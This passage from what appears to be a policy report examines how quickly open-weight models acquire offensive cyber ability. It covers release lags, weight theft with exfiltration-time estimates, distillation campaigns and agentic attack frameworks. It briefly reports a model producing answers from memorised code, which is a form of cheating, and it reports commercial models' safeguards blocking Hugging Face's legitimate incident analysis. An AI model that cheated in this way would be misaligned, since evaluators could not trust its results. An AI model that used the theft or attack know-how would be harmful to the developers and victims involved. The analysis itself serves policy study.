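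It is harder to tell whether Z.ai's training created a new ability or sharpened one that GLM-5.2 already had. GLM-5.2 had one attempt at each of the 41 tasks and reached the top level on none, but it might have succeeded occasionally in several hundred attempts. Tripling its time on ExploitGym raised its score only from 29 to 39, which did not come close to closing the gap with GLM-5.3. Running GLM-5.2 hundreds of times on the tasks that GLM-5.3 solved would give a better answer, and both models' weights are available.

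ExploitBench also has limits as a measure of danger. The institute tested V8 on its own, without the other protections of a real browser. The flaws were already public, so the model may have seen descriptions of them, or even finished attacks, during training. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found strong signs of this kind of memory when it inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

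Memorisation explains a high score better than it explains the difference between these two models. They share the same base model, so whatever it memorised in pretraining was available to both. Only material from the later training could have given GLM-5.3 an advantage from memorisation.

Japan's institute had concluded in an earlier assessment, published on 2 October and using GLM-5.2, that advanced attack ability had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. By then the weights of GLM-5.3 had been public for five weeks. An inspectorate that based its conversion times on such assessments would have to update those times within weeks of each major release.

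### Tests by Anthropic, Irregular and Epoch AI

Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced about five months earlier as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind, and that its safeguards are too weak to prevent much misuse. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, but the two government tests support the finding about ability.

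In one of Anthropic's results, the smaller Flash version built a reliable attack on Chrome for only $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to a September 2026 article on the French news site Le Fil IA. That article is an AI-written summary of another outlet's story, so the figure may be unreliable. The figure's significance also depends on which parts of Chrome were running and how much information the model had about the flaw at the start.

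Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole operation. Each of the 13 scenarios drew on real incidents and required a series of dependent steps in a simulated network. The model completed three scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) noted that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, although the leading closed models were still ahead. A model that builds good attacks on single programs may therefore still fail at most larger operations.

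Epoch AI came closest to real conditions by testing GLM-5.3 on current versions of Firefox. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the experiment, which was meant to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each version, GLM-5.3 could use only the information available on the day of release, including security fixes that Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. It had up to 48 hours to produce a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer.

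It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers reported one of the exploited flaws to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They expect the fix to make similar attacks harder.

The $1,000 covers only the final attack. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, or about $17,000 per version, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. Someone repeating the work would not need to rerun every failed experiment, but would still have to build much of the setup. The tests and setup count as preparation in the conversion process, and they seem to have cost far more than the attacks.

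The same approach failed against Chrome, even after the researchers spent about $100,000. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The two groups may have set quite different tasks, which could explain the apparent conflict with Anthropic's $20.40 result. An attack on a known flaw in one part of Chrome is much easier than one that defeats all the protections of the current version.

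At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent an H100 for 500 hours, which is 0.07% of the chip-hours a data centre with 1,000 chips can supply in a month. A compute inspector might have noticed Z.ai's training run, but would have almost no chance of noticing one of these attacks. Researchers still disagree about how much harm such attacks will add.

### Who could repeat the conversion

Z.ai's experience shows that a strong developer can add a dangerous ability in weeks without new pretraining, but not that a small group could. Z.ai was founded in 2019, has close ties to Tsinghua University and already had the training methods and staff that produced GLM-5.2. Interconnects calls it "an extremely skilled LLM organization" and suspects that it gets more out of its chips than OpenAI or Anthropic do.

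A small group would start with some of what Z.ai had, since the weights of GLM-5.2 are public and so is slime, the software Z.ai uses for RL. Z.ai's practice environments are not public, and OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that a few hundred puzzles are a poor substitute. The group might be able to buy environments, since Interconnects reports that American data companies sell them to Chinese developers, though the size of this market is uncertain.

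It might also have an AI agent build them. GLM-5.3 is better than GLM-5.2 at post-training other models. Z.ai reports that it scores 39.8% on PostTrainBench, up from 31.7% for GLM-5.2. Both scores are above the best in the original paper, but Z.ai ran its own tests and changed one of the checks for cheating, so the comparison with the paper is only approximate. No small group has publicly achieved a gain like Z.ai's, but lack of expertise is probably becoming less of a barrier to doing so.

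The difference between a major developer and a small group matters less for an agreement between governments, because a state that wanted to break the agreement could assign the work to its best company, which would already have the staff, software and practice tasks. The IAEA similarly assumes that a state has built its plants in advance. The few weeks Z.ai took are therefore a reasonable estimate for a well-prepared state, but almost anyone else who has to do the training would probably need longer.

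After 28 August, however, anyone who wanted GLM-5.3's abilities could download the finished weights and skip the environments, the RL and the thousand or more chips. Epoch AI attacked Firefox without training the model at all. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 showed about 410,000 downloads in a month, though this may count some users many times. Inspectors watching for diverted compute could have affected this access only by stopping Z.ai's training run or the release before the weights were public.

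## How capable weights reach other hands: release, theft and copying

Conversion is quick only for someone who already has capable weights, so an inspectorate also needs to know how soon a violator could get them. Most violators can wait until a developer publishes a good enough model. Those who cannot wait might steal the weights of a closed model, or train their own model on its answers.

### Release

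Open-weight models usually reach a given ability some months after the best closed models, a delay called the open-weight lag. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro level with closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

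AISI used two kinds of test. Its "narrow" tasks each measure one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or taking software apart to learn how it works. The comparison used 70 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight were for experts with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older.

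The other kind of test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and stalled after step 11. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had never been among the strongest closed models at hacking.

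AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It is also unclear whether a model that stalls lacks a security skill or has lost track of a long plan. For a violator who wants to carry out a whole operation, the reason hardly matters, and the longer lag is more relevant. The ranges are still easier than real networks because they have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

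The best open-weight result improved again within a month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best two completed all 32 in six and seven of ten attempts.

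CAISI's rating of GLM-5.2's hacking ability agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks, but CAISI put the model's overall ability further back, level with the six-month-old GPT-5.2. Z.ai had made a stronger claim, placing the model's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, or at most two months behind. CAISI checked this with PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 were about level on three mathematics contests, but both scored above 95%, so those tests could not have revealed much of a gap.

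### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Published estimates of the lag for 2026 range from two to ten months, partly because they measure different abilities. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May, using an index that combines many tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks models can complete. Estimates for hacking tend to be longer. The Decoder reports an estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from six to seven months earlier.

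Barry's October figure is at the top of AISI's July range, but this may not mean that open-weight developers slowed down. In April 2026, the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with models from before those advances and warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

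The measured lag depends at least as much on whether developers can see the test as on its subject. The best open-weight models perform like closed models from four to six months earlier on public benchmarks, and from eight to ten months earlier on private ones, whose questions nobody can train on. Developers of open-weight models may train on material that resembles the public tests, deliberately or not, which would make their models appear closer to the leaders than they are. The private figure could be too high, however, because some testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse.

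Even for a single model, the measured lag depends on the tester and the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and more than seven months behind on AISI's range, while CAISI (2026) estimated that the model's overall ability was about eight months behind.

The measured lag between open-weight and closed models also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it on the day a model's weights came out, counting from the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out. Counts made on release days therefore give the shortest figures. Earlier releases in the same data were 71 days behind (Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024), 130 days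 (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3), with no clear trend.

All these methods measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open-weight models. Open-weight models may take longer than that to reach the level of today's closed ones. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponded to a gap of 8 points on its index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The comparisons also usually start from a closed model's public release. Developers have stronger models before they release them, so an ability has existed for longer than the lag.

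For a violator interested in hacking, a reasonable working estimate of the lag between a closed model's release and a comparable open-weight model is four to seven months, with extremes of two and ten. The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish weights. Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December by Raschka's count. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the best downloadable model would be about six months behind instead of three.

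Many violators will not need a data centre to run the model they obtain. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from at most a year earlier. The finding concerns general ability and predates the current models, so the lag for hacking ability could be longer or shorter. If the pattern holds, an inspectorate that counts data-centre chips would no longer be able to track an ability about a year after it first appeared.

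### The warning before and after a release

A release is public, and the lag between closed and open-weight models gives months of notice that a comparable open-weight model is likely. Developers sometimes announce their plans too. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, Z.ai founder Jie Tang said publicly that his company would probably have an open model rivalling Anthropic's Fable before the end of 2026. Moonshot reached that level first, when its Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's measure in early November.

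The final warning before a release is much shorter. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their tests on 23 July, four days before that deadline. A government that wanted to stop the release after reading them would have had to persuade the developer within those four days, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. Criminals took an interest in GLM-5.2 within about a week of its release. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get past the model's refusals.

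The open-weight copy may also be much cheaper to use. A long run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Theft

A thief does not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up, and could even take a model that its developer has not released. The standard reference on this risk is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by RAND, a US research organisation. It describes 38 ways of attacking a developer, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws, and defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. The first level should stop amateurs; the second, professional hackers who take whatever is easy; the third, criminal groups and insiders; the fourth, routine operations by the most capable states; and the fifth, those states' highest-priority operations. RAND judged that no developer could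 yet reach the fifth level, and that doing so would probably require help from government security agencies.

Developers have since tightened their protections without claiming to reach that level. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted measures meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. It did not claim they would stop a sophisticated insider or a government determined to target the company. Such a government is the attacker that matters most in an agreement between governments.

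Once inside, a thief may need very little time. The transfer takes:

Time = (parameters × bytes per parameter × 8) ÷ bits per second

A model with 750 billion parameters, about the size of GLM-5.3, takes up 750 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. The table also gives times for a heavily compressed 217-gigabyte copy, the size of the smallest version of GLM-5.3 mentioned earlier.

| Route out | 750 gigabytes | 217 gigabytes |
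|---|---|---|
| Network link, 10 gigabits per second | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Network link, 1 gigabit per second | 1 hour 40 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Portable drive, 400 megabytes per second | 31 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Link limited to 10 megabits per second | 7 days | 2 days |
| Link limited to 1 megabit per second | 69 days | 20 days |

The last two rows show why developers try to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic included such limits in its 2025 measures. Under a strict limit, a theft that would have taken minutes takes days or weeks, and security staff might notice it in that time. Limits are harder to apply to machines that serve customers. A service with 100,000 conversations running at once, each producing 100 tokens per second at about four bytes per token, sends out 40 megabytes of text every second. The full set of weights is the same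 size as about five hours of that traffic.

Public evidence of stolen weights is scarce, and the best-known losses were leaks by people who had legitimate access. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a Mistral model. Both leaks became known because the weights appeared in public. A government that stole a model for its own use would keep the theft secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred.

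One US prosecution suggests that a theft can go unnoticed for about a year and a half. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). According to the indictment, he began uploading files in May 2022 and continued for about a year, and Google discovered this only around the end of 2023. The files described Google's chips and data-centre software, not model weights.

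Theft may therefore give no warning. The developer's security staff are most likely to notice it, through unusual outgoing traffic or file access, and intelligence agencies might learn of it by monitoring the thief. Other governments would depend on the developer or one of these agencies to tell them.

### Copying by distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher many questions or tasks, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes the student to produce similar ones. A company distilling its own model can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, but outside customers usually see only text. The student acquires some of the teacher's behaviour but not its weights, and how well it imitates the teacher depends on its own base model.

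Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is over distilling another company's model without its permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It based these attributions on internet addresses, payment methods and account data, some of which it traced to particular researchers.

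The training formula gives a rough estimate of the computing needed to train on such a collection. Suppose each exchange yields 2,000 tokens of training text. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 300 million tokens, the same amount as in the earlier fine-tuning example, which took 47 minutes on 64 H100s. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to 26 billion tokens and take about three days on the same chips, for a student model with 40 billion active parameters. Not every exchange was training text, however. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for RL, and that some developers used Claude to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks. Those uses save expert work in preparing for RL, but the developers still have to run the RL itself.

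Collecting the answers probably takes longer than fine-tuning on them, but it can start as soon as the teacher model is available. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The argument became diplomatic in July, when President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable (Nusca, 2026). Asked whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT models, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

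Fable's outputs could have contributed only to the last stage of K3's training, because by Raschka's count Fable had been public for about five weeks when Moonshot announced K3. When Moonshot released the weights, K3 matched closed models from 95 days earlier, before Fable's release. If Kratsios was right, about five weeks of copying improved K3 by an unknown amount but did not bring it up to Fable's level.

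In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made broader accusations in a joint advisory. They named six companies, including Z.ai, and said that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies alleged that Moonshot alone distilled 18 American models.

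The Associated Press (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce called the claims groundless and described distillation as common practice, including in the United States. The ministry had given a similar answer over Kimi K3, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

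The claim of large-scale querying of American models seems well supported, since Anthropic's account is detailed and others had seen similar activity. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service as early as 2024. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much harder to establish. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and uses the accusation to argue for export controls on chips, and Interconnects considers distillation a minor factor in GLM-5.3.

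How much distillation helps a violator depends on which ability is forbidden. The provider of a closed model can block questions about biological weapons, so a student model can learn little about them directly from that teacher model. Distillation can help more with hacking. The campaigns that Anthropic described collected examples of programming, tool use and long tasks. These are legitimate uses, but the same skills also seem to have made GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro better at building attacks. The student can learn these skills without learning the teacher's refusals.

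The teacher model's provider is the most likely to notice distillation. Anthropic looks for huge numbers of repetitive requests, concentrated on a few skills and spread over coordinated accounts. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but does not say how long before. Smaller campaigns are harder to detect, and so are requests mixed with those of ordinary customers. One network of resellers mixed requests in this way while running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

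Providers can also make distillation less useful. The American agencies advised them to change their responses to suspected accounts and to share what they learn with each other, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models*. Kratsios has argued that such measures will erode the abilities of companies that depend on distillation. A compute inspectorate would probably miss the distillation traffic and the short fine-tuning run that follows, so it would depend on the provider for any warning.

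## What recorded misuse shows about the steps after conversion

A violator who has obtained a capable model by any of these routes must still take further steps to cause harm, and the time these add depends on the kind of attack. There is a large record of cyberattacks since the summer of 2026. There is no comparable record for biology, where the best evidence is a laboratory trial with volunteers.

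### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* deals with "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a language model plan a break-in, issue commands and react to the results. Security testers normally use such software with the network owner's permission. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's view that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no new abilities. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. An agent might find in minutes an access key that had gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

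The framework that appears most often is ARTEX, which its developers released as open-source software in July. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the FBI says malicious use had begun by August. ARTEX disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October, but internet scans up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the removal had little effect, and attack software is evidently as hard to recall as published weights.

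The FBI's public warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" is the term US agencies must now use for AI. The bureau identified neither the agencies attacked nor the people responsible (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" automated attacks.

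CrowdStrike, a US security company, gave a much fuller account of one campaign in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). It reports that a Chinese espionage group began using ARTEX on 17 October and attacked more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The number of successful attacks is less clear. In *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, Kapko (2026) gives a figure of about 140, which includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. In *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, Zorz (2026) reports confirmed activity inside nine organisations.

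The change in speed is easier to establish. CrowdStrike had typically seen human intruders enter up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. People still chose the targets and intervened at important decisions. In one attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a file from 2022 containing access keys that the organisation had apparently never changed. The agent then worked quickly, but it depended on a file that someone had already obtained.

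A smaller campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America gives a rough timetable. The intruders broke in manually, explored for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Zorz, reporting on an investigation by the security company Kaspersky, writes that they controlled the network's main administrator accounts within three to four days of installing an AI agent. Microsoft recorded cases in another campaign where attackers gained privileged access to cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting them.

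Such attacks use little compute. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens of input. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, that takes 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 315 H100-hours at the 10% utilisation assumed earlier for generating text. The true figure was probably lower, because chips process input more efficiently than they generate text, and software can reuse work on text already processed. Even 315 chip-hours is only 0.04% of what a data centre with 1,000 chips supplies in a month.

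### Attacks with open weights and attacks with rented models

An attacker can use an open-weight model without holding its weights, because many companies, including the developers, sell access to such models over the internet. A company that hosts the model can close an attacker's account, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs a private copy. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, points out that the best-known successes against AI misuse, including Anthropic's shutdown of a largely autonomous Chinese campaign, all depended on the attacker being a company's customer.

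The public accounts seldom settle which kind of access the attackers had:

| Case | Model | Where the model ran |
|---|---|---|
| APT28, a Russian group, against Ukraine (identified June 2025) | Qwen2.5-Coder (open-weight) | Reached through Hugging Face's online service |
| Seven South Korean financial institutions (September–October 2026) | Mainly DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with GLM-5.3 (both open-weight) and Grok 4.6 | Not established |
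| Vapor Panda (October 2026) | Mostly DeepSeek, with an unidentified commercial model | Not established |
| Educational institutions in Africa and Latin America | Not named | Attackers' server |
| China-linked group observed by Google | Open-weight, not named | Victims' cloud systems |
| Storm-0940, a Chinese group, through the software company ConnectWise (October 2026) | Not named | Not established |
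| Campaigns in the FBI's December warning | Not named | Not established |

Google's case is the clearest example of attackers running open weights themselves. They used their victims' computing power, which is a problem for compute accounting because the work would have appeared in an innocent company's records. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", without saying how many attacks relied on each. A reseller passes requests to a model that someone else hosts, often a closed one, so attacks through resellers are evidence of AI misuse but not of what attackers do with open weights.

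None of these accounts describes an attacker retraining a model. Conversion time in the recorded attacks seems to have been zero, or close to zero if someone first removed a model's refusals. The rise in attacks also began before the most capable open weights were available. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker directing operations with DeepSeek models in July. On 25 August, three days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since adopting AI.

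GLM-5.3 may have added to the rise, but ARTEX came out a few weeks earlier, so we cannot separate their effects by date. Because the attackers mostly exploited old weaknesses, the framework probably mattered more than any model's skill at building new attacks.

### The disclosures of October

More unusual weaknesses were coming to light at the same time. In late October, people in the industry began to speak of "Black October" after a run of critical disclosures, including a flaw called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a widely used service for storing code. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, usually made so that its owner can fix it. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of the Linux kernel fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month.

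In early November, officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. CrowdStrike had judged on 23 October that obstacles to using PHP2Shell would probably prevent immediate widespread attacks. The NCSC's "marked rise" three weeks later is compatible with this, because the attacks behind it used familiar weaknesses. The flaws found in October could still cause harm later, because attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment demonstrated. How much harm they cause will depend largely on how quickly people install the fixes.

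### Thousands of modified models

The supply of models without safeguards has grown too. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. There were about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer on 11 November, gives a July count of more than 6,500. That count also includes models labelled "uncensored" or "heretic", so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth from May to July.

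Both counts rely on labels that uploaders choose, and they count a weak old model the same as an edited GLM-5.3. Researchers can learn more by testing the models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) searched 8,608 repositories for altered models and ran some of them on unsafe requests.

The dates of individual uploads are better evidence of conversion time than the totals. By 11 November, a week after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, one uploader was advertising an "unrestricted" version. The same person offers an edited GLM-5.3 that refuses 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's safeguards for its September study, and the model then complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive hacking, but similar models remain.

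It is uncertain how much these copies help attackers. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that mass distribution makes the edited models available to everyone else. The developer of one removal tool says an edited model is merely "an answering machine" and has legitimate uses. No public account of the autumn attacks identifies one of these copies as the attacker's model. Attackers may not have needed them, because the unedited GLM-5.2 refused no requests in SaferAI's tests.

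### Acceleration or disaster

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in early autumn that the danger had been exaggerated. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Anthropic's restricted model Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In his view, attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. He cited GLM-5.3, which he thought had crossed the same threshold. More than a month after its weights were released, he saw little public sign that much had changed.

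Others had predicted worse. Anthropic wrote in April that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos, and Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained the model.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) partly revised his position after the October disclosures. He still largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it", and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software. He gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had predicted a period of instability without predicting collapse. He kept his main reason for doubt, that harm requires several things to go wrong together.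 In the Firefox case, an attacker with a working exploit must still get people to visit the web page that contains it.

The record since then looks more like acceleration than disaster. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with October not quite over. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. But the count nearly tripled in a month, and if that growth continued for long, the distinction between acceleration and disaster would matter little to the victims.

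The record is a poor test of Lambert's original claim about a leak in April. GLM-5.3's weights appeared more than four months after Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who could use that time to find and fix flaws. GLM-5.3 also remained weaker than the best closed models. A leak in April would have given attackers and defenders the stronger model at the same time, and nobody can observe what would have followed. Anthropic's prediction is also hard to test, because it included no date or measure of severity.

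Lambert also argues that open models help to balance attack and defence, and there is at least one good example. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company asked leading commercial models to help analyse its records of the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026), its staff continued the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

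One emergency does not show that attackers and defenders gain equally from AI. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* cautions that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little when an agent makes a mistake on somebody else's network, whereas a defender's agent could shut down the systems it is supposed to protect. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature. Attackers' current frameworks generate a lot of traffic and are easy to detect, which gives defenders an advantage for now, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be stealthier.

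### The trial with 153 novices

In biology, the steps after conversion include physical work, and researchers have measured whether AI helps beginners do it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised trial run in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The researchers assigned 153 people with little relevant experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Participants then attempted five tasks that together represented much of the practical work of producing a virus in a laboratory.

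The main measure was how many people completed the core set of tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so in the group with AI, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without it. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could modestly hinder people or substantially help them.

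The trial is good evidence that AI did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in a few weeks. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because so few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025. Later models do better on virology tests, but models already did well on written biology tests when the trial began, and those scores did not translate into finished laboratory work. A trial of novices does not show what a trained biologist could do with the same help, much less a government laboratory, whose staff already have the physical skills.

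There is no recorded AI-enabled mass-casualty attack against which to check these results. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026) treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack with AI as a credible concern, but write about the first one as a future event. They make nine falsifiable predictions about how it might happen. Such an attack would be rare in any case, so a few years without one are only slight reassurance.

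### Where later steps delay harm

The fastest way to cause harm is to attack many poorly protected networks through known weaknesses. For such an attack, the steps after obtaining a model take hours or days, and the attacker can download most of the surrounding software. ARTEX went from release to misuse within weeks. The attacker must still do organisational work, such as choosing targets, gaining initial access and using stolen data. Criminal groups and intelligence services already do such work, so it limits how many attacks they can manage more than how soon they can start.

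Well-defended targets take longer. An attacker may need a flaw that nobody has fixed, a way to deliver the exploit, and enough care to avoid detection over a long series of steps. GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 simulated operations. That protection may be temporary. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have now solved AISI's hardest cyber range, and that the NCSC on 1 December called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". If open-weight models follow four to seven months behind, as earlier ones did, they would reach similar ability by about mid-2027.

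Physical work delays a biological attack much more, at least for people who lack laboratory skills. This delay does not depend on chip monitoring and would remain even if the weights were public. It is probably shortest for a state with its own laboratories.

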